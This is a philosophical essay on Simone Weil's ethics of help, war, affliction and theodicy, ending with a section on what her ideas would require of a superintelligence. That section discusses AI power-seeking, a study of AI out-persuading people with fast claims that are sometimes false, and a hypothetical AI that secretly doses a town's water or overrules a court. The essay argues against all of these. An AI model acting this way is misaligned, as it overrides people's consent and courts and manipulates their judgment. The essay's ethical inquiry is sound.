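A helper who correctly sees what someone needs can still dominate that person. The pain of a reviving "I" can turn people against a benefactor who has done nothing wrong, but Weil also described a case in which the benefactor is at fault. His love contains some contempt, which wounds the "I" again as soon as it wakes, and she called the resulting hatred "legitimate". Anger at a benefactor may therefore be an accurate response to the way he gave rather than ingratitude.

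Gratitude is also an unreliable sign that help has restored someone. Weil described people whose "I" is dead as taking any help without embarrassment. If she was right, a charity could look most successful where it was restoring nobody. But she then warned that such people may be most of those who come to any charitable work, and that remark seems to show some of the contempt she had just condemned.

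In "Human Personality", Weil described a cry that people utter inwardly when someone harms them, "Why am I being hurt?" She held that the cry is infallible, though people are often mistaken about what the harm is and who is causing it. So a helper has to believe that the harm is real but need not accept the sufferer's explanation of it. A man who blames his foreign neighbours for a rent he cannot pay is wrong about them but right that he is in trouble. The danger is that the helper may conclude he understands the man's life better than the man does. Asking the question about the king's wound helps guard against this, if the helper is willing to learn from the answer.

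Ens (2017) criticises Weil's account of compassion for refusing to depend on other people. He contrasts it with the writings of Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities for people with and without intellectual disabilities and described human flourishing as heart-to-heart dependence on one another. Ens has a point, because someone who only gives stays in the stronger position, however gently they give. Weil found it very hard to accept care. Thibon remembered that she left his house to work among strangers because he was treating her with too much consideration. Yet closeness can hide domination as well as prevent it, which makes Weil's insistence on distance look less cold. In 2020 L'Arche reported that Vanier had drawn women who sought his spiritual guidance into coercive sexual relationships.

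### War

Giving water to a wounded man overrides nobody's will, but fighting does, so war is a harder case. In 1936 Weil approved of the French government's decision not to intervene in Spain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she saw going to war as a surrender to the logic of power and prestige already present in fascism. She then joined the anarchists herself, though Thibon wrote that she made a point of never using her weapons. She was willing to risk her own life for the Republic but did not want a government to risk other people's. Even if she never fired, however, she still depended on comrades who did.

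Weil gave up pacifism after Germany and Italy made a military alliance in May 1939. She did not think then that her earlier position had been wrong. She argued that France was no longer strong enough to be generous, or even merely defensive. This fits her account of restraint, since only someone who has power can refuse to use it. But the earlier generosity harmed others. In 1938 she had argued against going to war over Czechoslovakia, and the Czechs would lose their country. By the standard of her own later draft, France owed them at least an honest explanation.

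In the chapter "Violence" in *Gravity and Grace*, Weil wrote that "Non-violence is no good unless it is effective." A young man had asked Gandhi about defending his sister. Weil thought Gandhi should have told him to use force unless he was as likely to succeed in protecting her without it. She added that the answer also depends on the adversary. For her, non-violence was therefore an ability people should try to acquire, and until they have it, they must not make someone else suffer because they lack it. The sister's danger makes it necessary to defend her, much as the wounded man's thirst makes it necessary to give him water.

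Weil set a stricter test for killing. She imagined that an enemy's life was linked to our own, so that both would die at the same moment. If we love life with our whole body and soul, and can still say truthfully that we want him to die, we have the right to kill him. The test rules out killing from a safe distance for convenience, and killing by people who are careless of others' lives because they no longer value their own. But it measures only what the killer would give up, so a fanatic who loves life might pass even though his victim has done nothing, and a mother defending a stranger's child might fail because she has children of her own to bring up.

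Weil also thought that force damages the people who use it, even in a good cause. In "Human Personality", she wrote that war intoxicates because it empties human lives of their reality and seems to turn people into puppets. She had seen this in Spain, and in a 1938 letter to the novelist Georges Bernanos she described men on her own side who smiled over a friendly meal as they told one another how many priests or "fascists" they had killed. If fighting is sometimes a duty, the people who do it still risk losing the attention that let them recognize the duty.

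With her plan for front-line nurses, Weil tried to bring that attention back to the battlefield. She wanted a small group of women volunteers, dressed in white, to parachute in and treat the wounded during the fighting, where many of the nurses would die. She hoped the sight of them would also weaken the prestige of the SS, who impressed people by their own readiness to die. Charles de Gaulle called the plan "crazy". The nurses would have carried water to the dying without commanding or killing anyone, and they would have shared the soldiers' danger. But they would not have replaced the soldiers, and by Weil's own rule that non-violence must be effective, the plan would have failed if more people had died protecting the nurses than the nurses saved.

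### God withdraws, but people must feed the hungry

Weil asked people to imitate a God who holds back from governing the world, but she did not think this meant leaving the wounded man to the necessity that put him in the ditch. Part of her reason was that God and human beings give up different things. In "Forms of the Implicit Love of God", Weil wrote that people do not have to renounce command over matter and souls, because they never had it. They give up only an imaginary place at the centre of the world. The Samaritan can give that up and still use his hands, oil and donkey to help. He is also already one of the world's causes, so when he carries water he uses necessity and does not suspend it.

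People can copy the impartiality of God's distance. Weil noted that Christ told his disciples to imitate the sun and the rain, which reach everyone alike. Her statement of obligations applies this to food, because it forbids anyone to make meeting a person's needs depend on their nationality, race or moral worth.

Weil's main answer, though, was that God does help. She wrote that he is in a hurry to come down to the afflicted. As soon as any soul consents, even the most wretched and misshapen, he rushes into it to look at the afflicted and listen to them through it. The helper may have no name for this presence or may not know about it. On this view, God loves the wounded man through the Samaritan, who is therefore not making up for God's absence. Weil gave human love two models in God, creation for its generosity and the Passion for its compassion. Someone who imitated only God's withdrawal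 in creation would leave out the compassion.

This works as an account of human duty, because it explains why people who give up being the centre of the world should be quicker to help than before, and why God's restraint doesn't excuse them from helping. It works less well for the man in the ditch, who lives because a Samaritan happened to take that road. If no one but the priest and the Levite had come by, God would have respected their freedom to ignore him, and he would have died. Weil held that anyone who has water nearby must give some to a man dying of thirst, and an almighty God could always do so. To exempt God, she has to say that God could not help the man without taking back command of the world, even though the Samaritan helps him without commanding anyone.

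## Does God's withdrawal excuse the suffering it allows?

In the "Decreation" chapter of *Gravity and Grace*, Weil listed crushing poverty, exhausting labour, cruelty, torture, violent death and disease, and wrote that "all these constitute divine love." She meant that they belong to necessity, the screen between God and creatures that lets them exist, and that God loves us by leaving the screen in place. But space, time and matter might have screened us from God just as well without bone cancer, and it is hard to see why people must also torture each other for the screen to work.

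In a 1942 letter from New York, quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Weil Waiting*, Weil told her friend Maurice Schumann that the suffering of the world "obsesses and overwhelms all of my faculties". McDade (2008) notes in *Simone Weil and Gerard Manley Hopkins on God, Affliction, Necessity and Sacrifice* that some interpreters have treated her ideas about affliction as the product of psychological problems. Her temperament may explain why she thought about suffering so much, but it doesn't determine whether she was right.

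### What affliction is

Weil's "The Love of God and Affliction" separates affliction from suffering in general. She was astonished that God has given affliction the power to seize and rule the souls of innocent people. At best, she wrote, someone marked by affliction keeps half their soul. She was not surprised that innocent people suffer torture, exile and prison, since criminals inflict these things, or that illness can paralyse a life, since nature works blindly.

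A violent toothache is nothing once it has stopped, but affliction lasts because it strikes the body, the mind and a person's social standing together. Weil thought that purely mental sorrow could be eased by thinking differently, whereas bodily pain keeps the mind fixed on the suffering. She also held that there is no real affliction without social degradation or the fear of it. A mountaineer who loses his toes to frostbite may be in agony, but his friends will probably admire him. A woman beaten by the police and shunned by her neighbours may come to believe that she deserved it.

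Weil thought afflicted people feel the guilt and defilement that criminals ought to feel and usually don't. Friar Musings' *Affliction and Simone Weil* (2024) quotes her description of affliction as "an uprooting of life", something close to death. Affliction also isolates people, because they have no words for what has happened to them. People who have never been afflicted cannot imagine it, and those who have are in no state to help. Weil concluded that compassion for the afflicted is impossible, and that when it does occur, it is a greater miracle than walking on water.

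Affliction also changes a person's relation to time. Weil observed in her notebooks that it becomes a little lighter when people think it will stop almost at once or will never stop, but that nobody can bear to think that it simply *is*. Eventually, she wrote, people can bear neither for it to continue nor for someone to deliver them from it. In the essay she said that affliction can make the soul its accomplice, so that a person stops looking for a way out even when there is one.

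### How affliction takes away consent

Weil thought that only creatures' free answer could justify creation, but affliction damages their ability to give one. She wrote in her notebooks that free will takes more energy than bare survival, and that extreme affliction leaves no energy beyond what survival requires.

Weil wrote that in affliction God seems more absent than a dead man, and there is nothing to love. If the soul then stops loving, God's absence becomes final. To prevent this, the soul has to go on loving in the void, or at least *wanting* to love, even if only with an infinitely small part of itself. If it does, she wrote, God will one day show himself and reveal the beauty of the world, as he did to Job.

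But some people may not have even that small part left. Weil wrote that when affliction destroys a person's "I" from outside, she could imagine only annihilation for that person. If so, God withdrew to make room for consent but left the world to a mechanism that destroys people's power to consent, including people who had never refused him anything. This is a harder problem than pain because it defeats the purpose of God's abdication.

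According to Meaney's *Rejoinder*, Weil was anguished by the thought that some people might have no access to salvation, and so held that everyone must have at least an implicit choice for or against God. Weil's "Human Personality" suggests how everyone could have this choice. She wrote that in slaves who have suffered too many blows, the place in the heart that cries out against evil may seem dead but "is never quite dead," though it can no longer cry out and has sunk into silent lament.

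This contradicts the notebook entry, and the essay deserves more weight because Weil wrote it as a continuous argument. In the essay, affliction silences people without completely destroying their capacity for good. But a silent lament is not consent, and Weil would never have let a master claim that his slave had agreed because some buried part of the slave might have done so. It is also hard to see what could disprove her claim about this buried part, since she said it might give no sign of life.

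### Why Weil would not justify God

The German philosopher Leibniz coined the word *theodicy* for the attempt to reconcile God's goodness with the existence of evil. He argued that a perfect God must have chosen the best of all possible worlds, so its evils must be necessary for a better whole. Philosophers still write theodicies. *A Luzzattian world-building theodicy* (Ron, 2026) draws on the eighteenth-century kabbalist Moshe Chaim Luzzatto's idea that God wanted his creatures to take part in creating the world.

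Weil did not want an excuse for the suffering that God's withdrawal allows. She wrote that if this were the best world God could make, he could not do very much. She agreed with Ivan Karamazov, the unbelieving brother in Dostoevsky's novel, who will not accept a future harmony if it requires one child's tear. She wrote that no reason anyone could offer as compensation would make her consent to that tear.

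Weil objected that compensation stops us from seeing suffering as it is. If a bereaved mother hears that her son's death has brought the village together, she is being asked to look at the village instead of her son. Weil thought we have to accept what is bitter because it is bitter, without using our acceptance to make it less bitter. She also objected that justifying evil damages charity. She didn't spell out how, but people who believe that a famine serves some higher purpose may feel less urgency about ending it.

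Ivan tells his brother that he is returning his ticket to the harmony. Weil would instead accept the child's tear, and even "a world which was nothing but evil", for one reason: "God willed it." She said only supernatural love could understand this reason. It sounds much like the worship of power she condemned in others, since a tyrant's subjects could say the same. She could reply that she would consent because God is good, and that he willed the order of necessity without arranging this particular tear.

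But Ivan Karamazov complains that even a mother has no right to forgive her son's torturer for what the boy suffered. By her own standard of consent, Weil could accept her own suffering but not a child's on the child's behalf.

Weil also offered something close to a theodicy. In the chapter "The Cross", she wrote that love is as great as the distance it has to cross, and that God and creatures are as far apart as possible so that love can be as great as possible. "That is why evil can extend to the extreme limit," she added. This explains evil by a good that could not exist without it, but Ivan Karamazov could still ask whether that good is worth a child's tears.

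### A use for suffering

Weil thought Christianity was great because it seeks no supernatural remedy for suffering, only "a supernatural use for it." But a use for suffering is not a reason for it, just as sailors can build a raft from the planks of a wreck though the ship did not sink to supply them.

She explained this use with the image of a nail, in a passage reprinted in Liber Locorum Communium (2011). The head of the nail is the whole of necessity, spread through space and time, and its point rests on the centre of one soul. When a hammer strikes the head, the full shock reaches the point. The soul cannot escape, but it can keep its love turned toward God. If it does, the nail pierces the screen between them, and the soul comes into God's presence without leaving the place where its body is.

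In a notebook passage quoted in The Marginalian (2015), Weil wrote that a tiny part of the soul consents to pain continuing while the rest wants it to stop, which divides the soul as if by a two-edged sword. She added that it is better to use the sufferings chance brings than to impose discipline on oneself. She also told people to make every effort to avoid affliction, and meant her advice about using suffering only for the affliction that reached them anyway.

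Weil's description of affliction as "a marvel of divine technique" fits poorly with her account of God's abdication. A technique is a means to an end. If God devised affliction to bring souls to him, then that purpose is the reason affliction exists, and the technique has failed with the people it crushes. It would be more consistent to say that affliction comes from necessity, because God has given up command of the world, and that he can still reach a soul in affliction.

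One can also accept Weil's description of affliction and question her explanation of the love it reveals. Worms, in *Elle me gouverne, mais ne me convertit pas*, suggests that affliction both breaks the soul and shows it that it exists "in relation", and asks whether the love that can answer affliction has to be love of God. A prisoner may survive because the man in the next bunk shares his bread, and neither may think about God. Weil would have said that God was present in the sharing without being named, because she thought compassion for the afflicted was a miracle that nobody could feel without God's help. But someone who has seen prisoners look after one another may think such compassion is rare without being miraculous.

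### God on the cross

Weil wrote in one of her stranger notes that suffering makes human beings superior to God, and that the Incarnation was necessary to keep this superiority from being a scandal. The crucifixion had all three sides of affliction: Christ was in agony, believed his Father had abandoned him, and died as a convicted criminal while people mocked him.

Weil emphasized the shame of the crucifixion. She called the cross "penal suffering", and held that people can choose any degree of heroism or self-denial but cannot choose penal suffering. She distinguished Christ, who begged to be spared and looked to his friends for comfort, from the martyrs who died joyfully because they felt God close to them. She called healing the sick and raising the dead an "almost low part" of his mission, and saw his cry that God had forsaken him as the real proof that Christianity is divine.

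So the God who withdrew also underwent his own absence. This answers the complaint that God asks creatures to bear something he has never borne, but it does not show that anyone had to bear it. In London, Weil tried to eat no more than people in France were getting, which was an act of solidarity but did not give them more food. If God can end a suffering, sharing it does not explain why he doesn't end it. He also consented to the cross, while most victims did not consent to their suffering.

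Christians usually add that Christ rose from the dead, which promises victims more than his company in suffering. Weil wrote in *Letter to a Priest* (1942) that the cross was enough for her, and that faith would be easier if the Gospels did not mention the resurrection. Church Life Journal contrasts her with John of the Cross on this point, and explains that for Weil the person who accepts affliction becomes an instrument through which Christ can help other afflicted people. This gives affliction some purpose for the people who can accept it. The rest remain broken, and Weil would not promise them that God would compensate them in heaven, because she thought such a promise was another way of filling the void.

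### Fritts's argument

In *The Idea of the Absence of God in Simone Weil*, Sheppard (1982) argued that God's non-intervention is Weil's central idea, and that we have to consider it together with human affliction and God's perfection. The philosopher Megan Fritts uses the same idea in *Creation as divine absence* (2026) to argue that philosophers have posed the problem of evil on assumptions that Weil would reject. She doesn't present her argument as a theodicy.

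The problem comes in several forms. In its logical form, evil is incompatible with a God who is perfectly good and all-powerful. In its evidential form, the amount of pointless suffering makes God improbable. Ivan's form leaves God's existence open and argues that nobody should worship a being who allows horrors he could prevent. Fritts finds that most versions share three assumptions:

- A perfectly good being prevents suffering unless doing so would cost some greater good.
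- An all-powerful being could have prevented any particular case of suffering.
- Suffering is bad and ought to be prevented.

Her alternative can be set out in steps:

1. Creatures exist only where God has withdrawn.
2. If God entered that space, they would cease to exist as creatures.
3. So God cannot adjust particular events in the world.
4. God is the source of good, so a world from which he has withdrawn will contain a great deal of evil.
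5. If such a God exists, we should therefore expect to find terrible evils that he does not prevent.

Fritts illustrates this with light and shadow. A shadow is a place where something blocks the light, so light can affect a shadow only by destroying it. On this picture, anyone who imagines God improving the world piece by piece, like a child with a toy train set, misunderstands what a creator is. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a deer that burns slowly to death in a forest fire, alone, for no apparent purpose. A God who decided whether to allow each event would need a reason for allowing this one, but Fritts's God makes no such decision and so needs no reason.

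The argument is mainly against the assumption that God could have prevented any particular case of suffering. It is compatible with the idea that a good being prevents what suffering it can, because God could have prevented this suffering only by creating nothing that suffers. Fritts also thinks Weil complicates the belief that suffering is simply bad, since affliction can be a way to God, though she stresses how fully Weil recognised its horror.

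Fritts concedes that appealing to God's withdrawal may only move the problem back to his decision to create. God would have known that he could not control what happened to his creatures and that much of it would be terrible. She cites Nicholas Everitt, who asks whether God and a world together are better or worse than God alone. If they are better, God alone was not the best there could be, and if they are worse, it is hard to see why he created anything. She also cites the scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* where Ivan asks his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, whether he would make everyone happy if it required torturing one creature to death, and Alyosha says he would not.

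She answers that love does not involve calculation. People cannot usually prove that they were right to have a child, and Van Gogh could not have proved that he ought to paint *The Starry Night*. She grants that there may be no answer to why God created, but suggests that the same is true of most decisions to create. But paint doesn't suffer, so Van Gogh had much less to justify. Having a child is a closer comparison, though a couple who knew that their child would be tortured would have a very strong reason not to have one. Parents also care for their children when they are ill, whereas Weil's God withdraws.

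### Could God return a little?

Fritts's argument works only if God is unable to intervene. The God of "Forms of the Implicit Love of God" has the power to intervene and, because he creates perpetually, holds back at every moment. He is like a lifeguard who has resolved to stay out of the water, who is answerable for every swimmer who drowns within his reach even if he had a good reason for the resolution.

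The best reply is that God can't rescue people because his approach would destroy them. Some of Weil's notebook entries support this. Fritts quotes one in which God's direct causal power in the world is "infinitely small", and another in which his approach would make us disappear. If these are right, God isn't answerable for each failure to rescue someone. But he is still answerable for the arrangement that prevents him from doing so, which Weil said he willed knowing its effects. A man who foresees an accident and throws away the key to the control room can't excuse himself by saying that the door was locked. Weil also ruled out the usual defence of God's decision, because she refused to say that any good makes up for the suffering.

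It is also doubtful that every return by God would destroy the creature. A candle in a dark room thins the shadows without removing most of them, so the comparison with light suggests that God could come a little closer without ending the world. Weil's own beliefs suggest this too. She believed that God lived as a man in Galilee and healed sick people without destroying them, and that she herself survived Christ taking possession of her while she was reciting a poem. If God quietly dissolved a clot in a child's brain, the child would see far less of him than the disciples did.

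Weil's image of the sea that does not spare boats suggests a better reply. If God dissolved a blood clot to save one child, he would seem to owe the same to the next. Eventually he would be governing everything, and people's actions would have no reliable consequences. This is a good answer to anyone who wants God to remove all suffering, but it doesn't show that he should remove none. He could sometimes intervene without governing everything, just as a mother can pull her son out of a pond without taking over his life.

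Weil's account suggests that God could prevent only the affliction that destroys people's power to consent, which would protect the freedom he withdrew to make possible. He might not even have to intervene, because on her account he willed the order of necessity, and he could have willed one in which nerves stopped carrying pain beyond a certain point. Matter would have obeyed those laws just as perfectly. Weil wrote that the world has to be foreign to our desires, but a gentler world would still have disappointed us often enough. The objection stands on this point because she can explain why God does not rescue people from the order he chose, but not why he chose one this cruel.

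### Does loving necessity protect the people who do harm?

Religious responses to evil can also be morally wrong in themselves. Without discussing Weil, Watts (2024) argues in *The Ethical Problem of Evil* that typical religious practices involve failures of ethical acknowledgement. Weil would have agreed about practices that comfort people by making suffering look like a bargain. But she asked people to love necessity, and victims who learned to do that might accept harm that someone could have stopped.

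A 2025 article in the Church Times discusses what Weil could teach churches about survivors of child sexual abuse. It describes how Jean-Marc Sauvé, who led the independent commission on abuse in the French Catholic Church, met hundreds of survivors over two years and said that their pain had entered his own flesh. Weil's account of affliction seems to fit many of these survivors closely. The harm was bodily, psychological and social, and the child often felt the shame that belonged to the abuser. But people can prevent abuse, unlike a storm at sea. A bishop who knew what a priest had done could have removed him, and that bishop would benefit if survivors learned to love necessity.

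Weil can be defended against the charge that she taught victims to submit, because she never asked anyone to accept a harm that people could still prevent. She held that everyone has a duty to relieve suffering, and wrote that plunging unprepared people into affliction kills their souls. On her principles, only the sufferer can accept the suffering, and nobody else may recommend acceptance instead of helping.

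Some of her notes are still dangerous when applied to victims of abuse. In the chapter "Evil" she told people to treat the wrongs they suffer as a cure for the wrongs they have committed. This is a terrible thing for an abused child to read, because the child has done nothing that needs curing. In another note she advised helpers to endure the ingratitude of broken people as one endures affliction, without "referring it back to particular people". That may save a helper from resentment, but a survivor of clerical abuse who gives evidence has to name the abuser and whoever moved him to another parish, and say when the abuse happened.

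## What would Weil's ethic require of a superintelligence?

Weil wrote nothing about thinking machines, so any answer has to extrapolate from her ideas. A superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, might be able to save a great many lives, but it might also be able to run people's lives without their agreement. The blog post *Alignment is the problem of God's love* argues that anyone who hopes to build a benevolent superintelligence has to decide whether a loving god should let people harm themselves or guide them as a parent would, even against their will. People have argued about this for centuries without agreeing, but Weil took a definite side.

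### What she wrote about machines

Weil came closest to the subject in "Algebra", a short chapter of *Gravity and Grace*, where she called money, mechanization and algebra the three monsters of contemporary civilization. A pupil who knows the rules of algebra can solve an equation by moving letters about, without thinking of the quantities they stand for. Weil thought modern societies worked in much the same way. People inherit methods they do not understand, and so many steps separate an effort from its result that nobody can hold the connection in mind. She wrote that because a collective cannot think, its thought passes into signs and machines, so that "it is the thing which thinks" and the human being becomes a thing.

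Weil's complaint was about what people become when they carry out procedures they cannot understand. She was not predicting AI, and the machines of her day did not think, but her complaint still applies when a machine does its job well. A doctor who passes on an AI's diagnosis without knowing why it is right resembles the pupil moving letters about. Yet Weil dismissed a return to primitive life as a lazy solution. She wanted people to recover their contact with the world within their existing civilization, and thought they should try even though the task was beyond them.

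### The ruler and the creature

In Weil's account of the world, a superintelligence could occupy either God's place, as a ruler who abdicates, or the human place, as a creature who gives up a false claim to be the centre.

Whether a superintelligence models itself on Weil's God or on a creature makes a practical difference. Weil's God lets necessity run its course, so a superintelligence that copied him could watch a dam crack above a village and say nothing, out of respect for the villagers' freedom. A creature could not excuse its silence that way, as Weil's example of the man dying of thirst shows.

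A superintelligence would be a creature, made by people, and since it did not make the world, nobody would owe their existence to its keeping out of the way. It would also have reason to doubt its own view, because its goals would come from a training process that might have gone wrong. But it might have a good deal of real command to renounce, whereas human beings, on Weil's account, have none. It would therefore have to hold back from ruling, as God does, and also help, as the Samaritan does. Usually it could do both, since the Samaritan helped the wounded man without ruling anyone, but this would be difficult when people refuse the help.

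Writers disagree about whether such a machine would feel anything like gravity, Weil's name for the pull to expand and dominate. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* on how far we should try to control the future, quotes Nietzsche's idea that every body strives to master all space and thrusts back whatever resists it. This idea is very close to Weil's comparison of the soul to a gas. Carlsmith reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, expects almost any sufficiently intelligent agent to seek power by default, because power helps with nearly every goal. Carlsmith thinks the risk is disturbingly large, but he considers the claim that nearly all such agents will converge on dangerous power-seeking one of the weaker parts of the case.

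On Yudkowsky's view, a superintelligence would seek power only as a means to other ends. Weil thought power trapped people in this way. In the chapter "Metaxu", she called power "means at its purest" and said that for this very reason it becomes the supreme end for those who have not understood. An AI that gathered computers to cure diseases, but never judged that it had enough to begin, would fit her description, and so would the company that built it.

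### Six requirements

Weil's texts yield at least six requirements for a being in this position:

1. It should not rule people merely because it can, even if it knows best. This is her answer to the Athenians at Melos.
2. It should treat weaker beings as equals who may refuse, like the just person in "Forms of the Implicit Love of God". A superintelligence that asked permission and then went ahead after a no would only have been polite.
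3. It should not obtain consent by changing what people "read" in the things around them. The chapter "Readings" condemns forcing a reading on anyone.
4. It should answer urgent need, whoever is in need, as her 1943 statement of obligations demands.
5. It should help without making people dependent on it and without expecting thanks. The Samaritan pays the innkeeper and travels on.
6. It should leave a world whose rules people can learn and act in. In her account of providence, the sea does not alter its waves to spare a boat, so sailors can study it.

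Gratitude would in any case be a poor guide to how well a superintelligence was treating people. In "The Social Imprint", Weil wrote that powerful people who carry oppression beyond a certain point end by making their slaves adore them. She reasoned that nobody can bear to be another's plaything, so people with no way out persuade themselves that they obey gladly, and some do even more than they have to. If a superintelligence had a billion devoted users, their devotion would not show that they were free to leave.

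The same chapter explains why the rules matter. A slave is subject to a master and a citizen to laws, and Weil held that this difference remains even if the master is gentle and the laws are harsh. People who depend on somebody's whim have to wait for whatever the next moment brings, so they cannot plan or use what they do now to shape the future. A superintelligence that reviewed everyone's wishes each morning and granted the best of them would put the whole world in that position, however generous it was.

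A superintelligence could also do damage without ruling anyone. Weil wrote that nobody should lose the home, country, traditions and culture that "warm and nourish the soul". If an AI gave better advice than the village teacher and the midwife, people might stop going to them, and the village would lose something that nobody in it had decided to give up. The requirement about dependence is therefore hard to meet when helping on a large scale, whereas Weil's Samaritan could travel on because he had helped only one man for one night.

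### Is consent free when one side argues much better?

A superintelligence would not need to threaten people if it could reliably persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well existing AI systems persuade. They ran four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or an AI, and nobody told the participants which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

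The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best persuaders in most groups. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for weeks. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group moved people towards its side compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
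|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. It brought no statistically significant improvement. Limiting the AI worked much better. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

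The AI, then, seems to have persuaded people by making so many claims. Few people can weigh 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner had been inaccurate. Nothing in these conversations resembled force in the ordinary sense, and Weil's ideal teacher would also give a pupil facts, leaving the pupil free to judge. But if people agree because the claims arrive faster than they can examine them, they are trusting an authority while believing that they have judged for themselves.

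Human persuaders also make claims that nobody checks, and we do not usually say that a champion debater has enslaved her audience. Thibon recalled, in his introduction to Weil's notes, that she would go on arguing "*ad infinitum*" in a monotonous voice until he was worn out. But Thibon could argue back or leave, and a voter who hears one good debater will probably hear another from the other side. In the first two studies, no human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI. If everybody consulted the same superintelligence, no human opponent could make an equally strong case against it.

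The effects had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A persuader seeking only a yes could therefore hold the vote the same afternoon. To seek people's consent in Weil's sense, it could instead say that it was an AI, put the opposing case, write no faster than people can think, and ask again after some months. These precautions would reduce its influence but not remove it, because even the slowed AI moved people about as far as trained debaters did.

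The study's participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and friends or family doctors might be harder to beat at persuasion. But the persuaders were commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

### A town votes against saving its own lives

Suppose a town has 10,000 voters and a superintelligence has found a water treatment that would prevent about 50 deaths a year among them. The town rejects it by 6,000 votes to 4,000. For simplicity, suppose also that the superintelligence is right about the deaths, the treatment harms nobody, and everyone runs the same risk. Then of the roughly 50 voters who die each year for lack of the treatment, about 30 will have voted against it and 20 for it.

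Imposing the treatment would save all 50. The superintelligence could do this openly, or it could dose the reservoir at night and let the town believe that its vote had counted. Either way it would be commanding because it could, and the secret method is worse because nobody could protest. Weil's God also hides, but he does so to let people's choices take effect, while this machine would be hiding to override them. The case for imposing the treatment is strengthened, though, by the fact that the 6,000 have refused it for the 4,000 as well as for themselves. A majority that makes its neighbours drink dangerous water is also using superior strength.

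Persuasion looks like a better way to save all 50, but the support it wins might not last. The superintelligence would need to win over 1,001 opponents, about one in six. In the persuasion study, 48% of the people who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. At that rate, 2,880 opponents would change sides, and the treatment would win by 6,880 votes to 3,120. This is a rough estimate, since some people might have changed their answers anyway. But if the conversions faded as the participants' attitudes did, about 400 would remain after ten months, and the town would again be against the treatment, by 5,600 to 4,400. It is hard to say that the town consented if the result depended on the date of the vote. Weil's respect for truth would require the superintelligence to tell people what it knows, but it should not keep talking until it wins.

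If instead it makes the offer and waits, it behaves like Weil's God, who comes to the soul as a beggar, and it doesn't override the 6,000 voters. But 20 people a year die after asking for help it could have given, and Weil would not have let the Samaritan wait for the passers-by to change their minds. Someone who turns away a beggar mainly harms himself, while these voters are also refusing help meant for others.

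Treating only those who ask fits Weil's texts best. The superintelligence could put a filter on the tap of every household that wants one. This would immediately save about 20 lives a year, respect the 6,000 people's refusal for their own water, and let any of them change their minds at any time without another vote. If half of them eventually did, it would save 15 more.

At first, about 30 people a year would still die of what we have supposed is a mistake. Weil would not have wanted the superintelligence to fit the filters and forget about them. Her question to the wounded king, "What are you going through?", would be a good one to ask the people who voted no. Perhaps the council once lied to them about a chemical spill, or perhaps they don't mind the treatment but do not want a machine in charge of their water. In the second case, the superintelligence could hand the controls to the town's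 engineers, a solution it would not have found by arguing about death rates.

The solution also depends on filters that can treat the water at home. If the treatment worked only at the reservoir, one group would have to drink what the other had chosen, and Weil's principle of mutual consent would not settle which group. A superintelligence would have less excuse than a town council for claiming that these were the only options, because it could probably design a separate supply. If the majority had banned the treatment even in private homes, the machine should argue the minority's case in public and in the courts. It should not smuggle in filters, because it would then be deciding for itself which laws are binding.

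The case is harder if the town also has 2,000 children who face the same risk, so that ten die each year, six of them in families that voted no. The parents' refusal is not the children's own, just as the mother in Ivan Karamazov's argument could not forgive the torturer on her son's behalf. Weil thought that a young man should use force to protect his sister if nothing gentler was likely to work. The gentlest step here would be to offer treated water openly at school, where thirsty children could drink it. If some parents forbade that, the superintelligence could take the matter to a court, as hospitals do when parents refuse a blood transfusion for a child.

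But the court might side with the parents. Then the superintelligence would have to either overrule the court or let children die whom it could easily save. If it overruled the court, it could later justify overruling anyone by finding a vulnerable person who would benefit. Weil does not say which is worse, but her writings rule out the view that the parents' consent settles the matter.

### What writers on AI have proposed

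Yudkowsky arrived at something like the sixth requirement by thinking about law. In *Free to Optimize*, he explained that courts follow precedent, even though later judges may know more than earlier ones, because predictable law lets people plan their own lives. He thought this mattered more than having each judge try to make the world perfect. He feared that a very powerful helper could spoil people's lives by cutting the link between their choices and what happens to them, or by being so reliable that they stopped trying.

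His example is an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 and gives you the missing $250. You seem to have earned almost everything yourself, but if you had done nothing, the AI would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to the total. A second AI could give you $1,000,000 outright and let you keep whatever you earn on top of it. It would give you 4,000 times as much but interfere less, because every dollar you earned would add to your total. Weil had described the loss in the first case in "The Social Imprint", where she wrote that people are slaves in so far as alien wills come between their actions and the effects.

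As a remedy, Yudkowsky suggested a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for people to use, and otherwise free of "meddling gods". He observed that people do not pray to gravity to ignore their aeroplanes, because they understand how gravity works and that it makes no exceptions. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a good superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background like the laws of nature, and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. This is very close to Weil's abdication. It also avoids one of the worst objections to her God, that he chose a needlessly cruel order of nature, since Yudkowsky's superintelligence would choose a kinder one before it withdrew.

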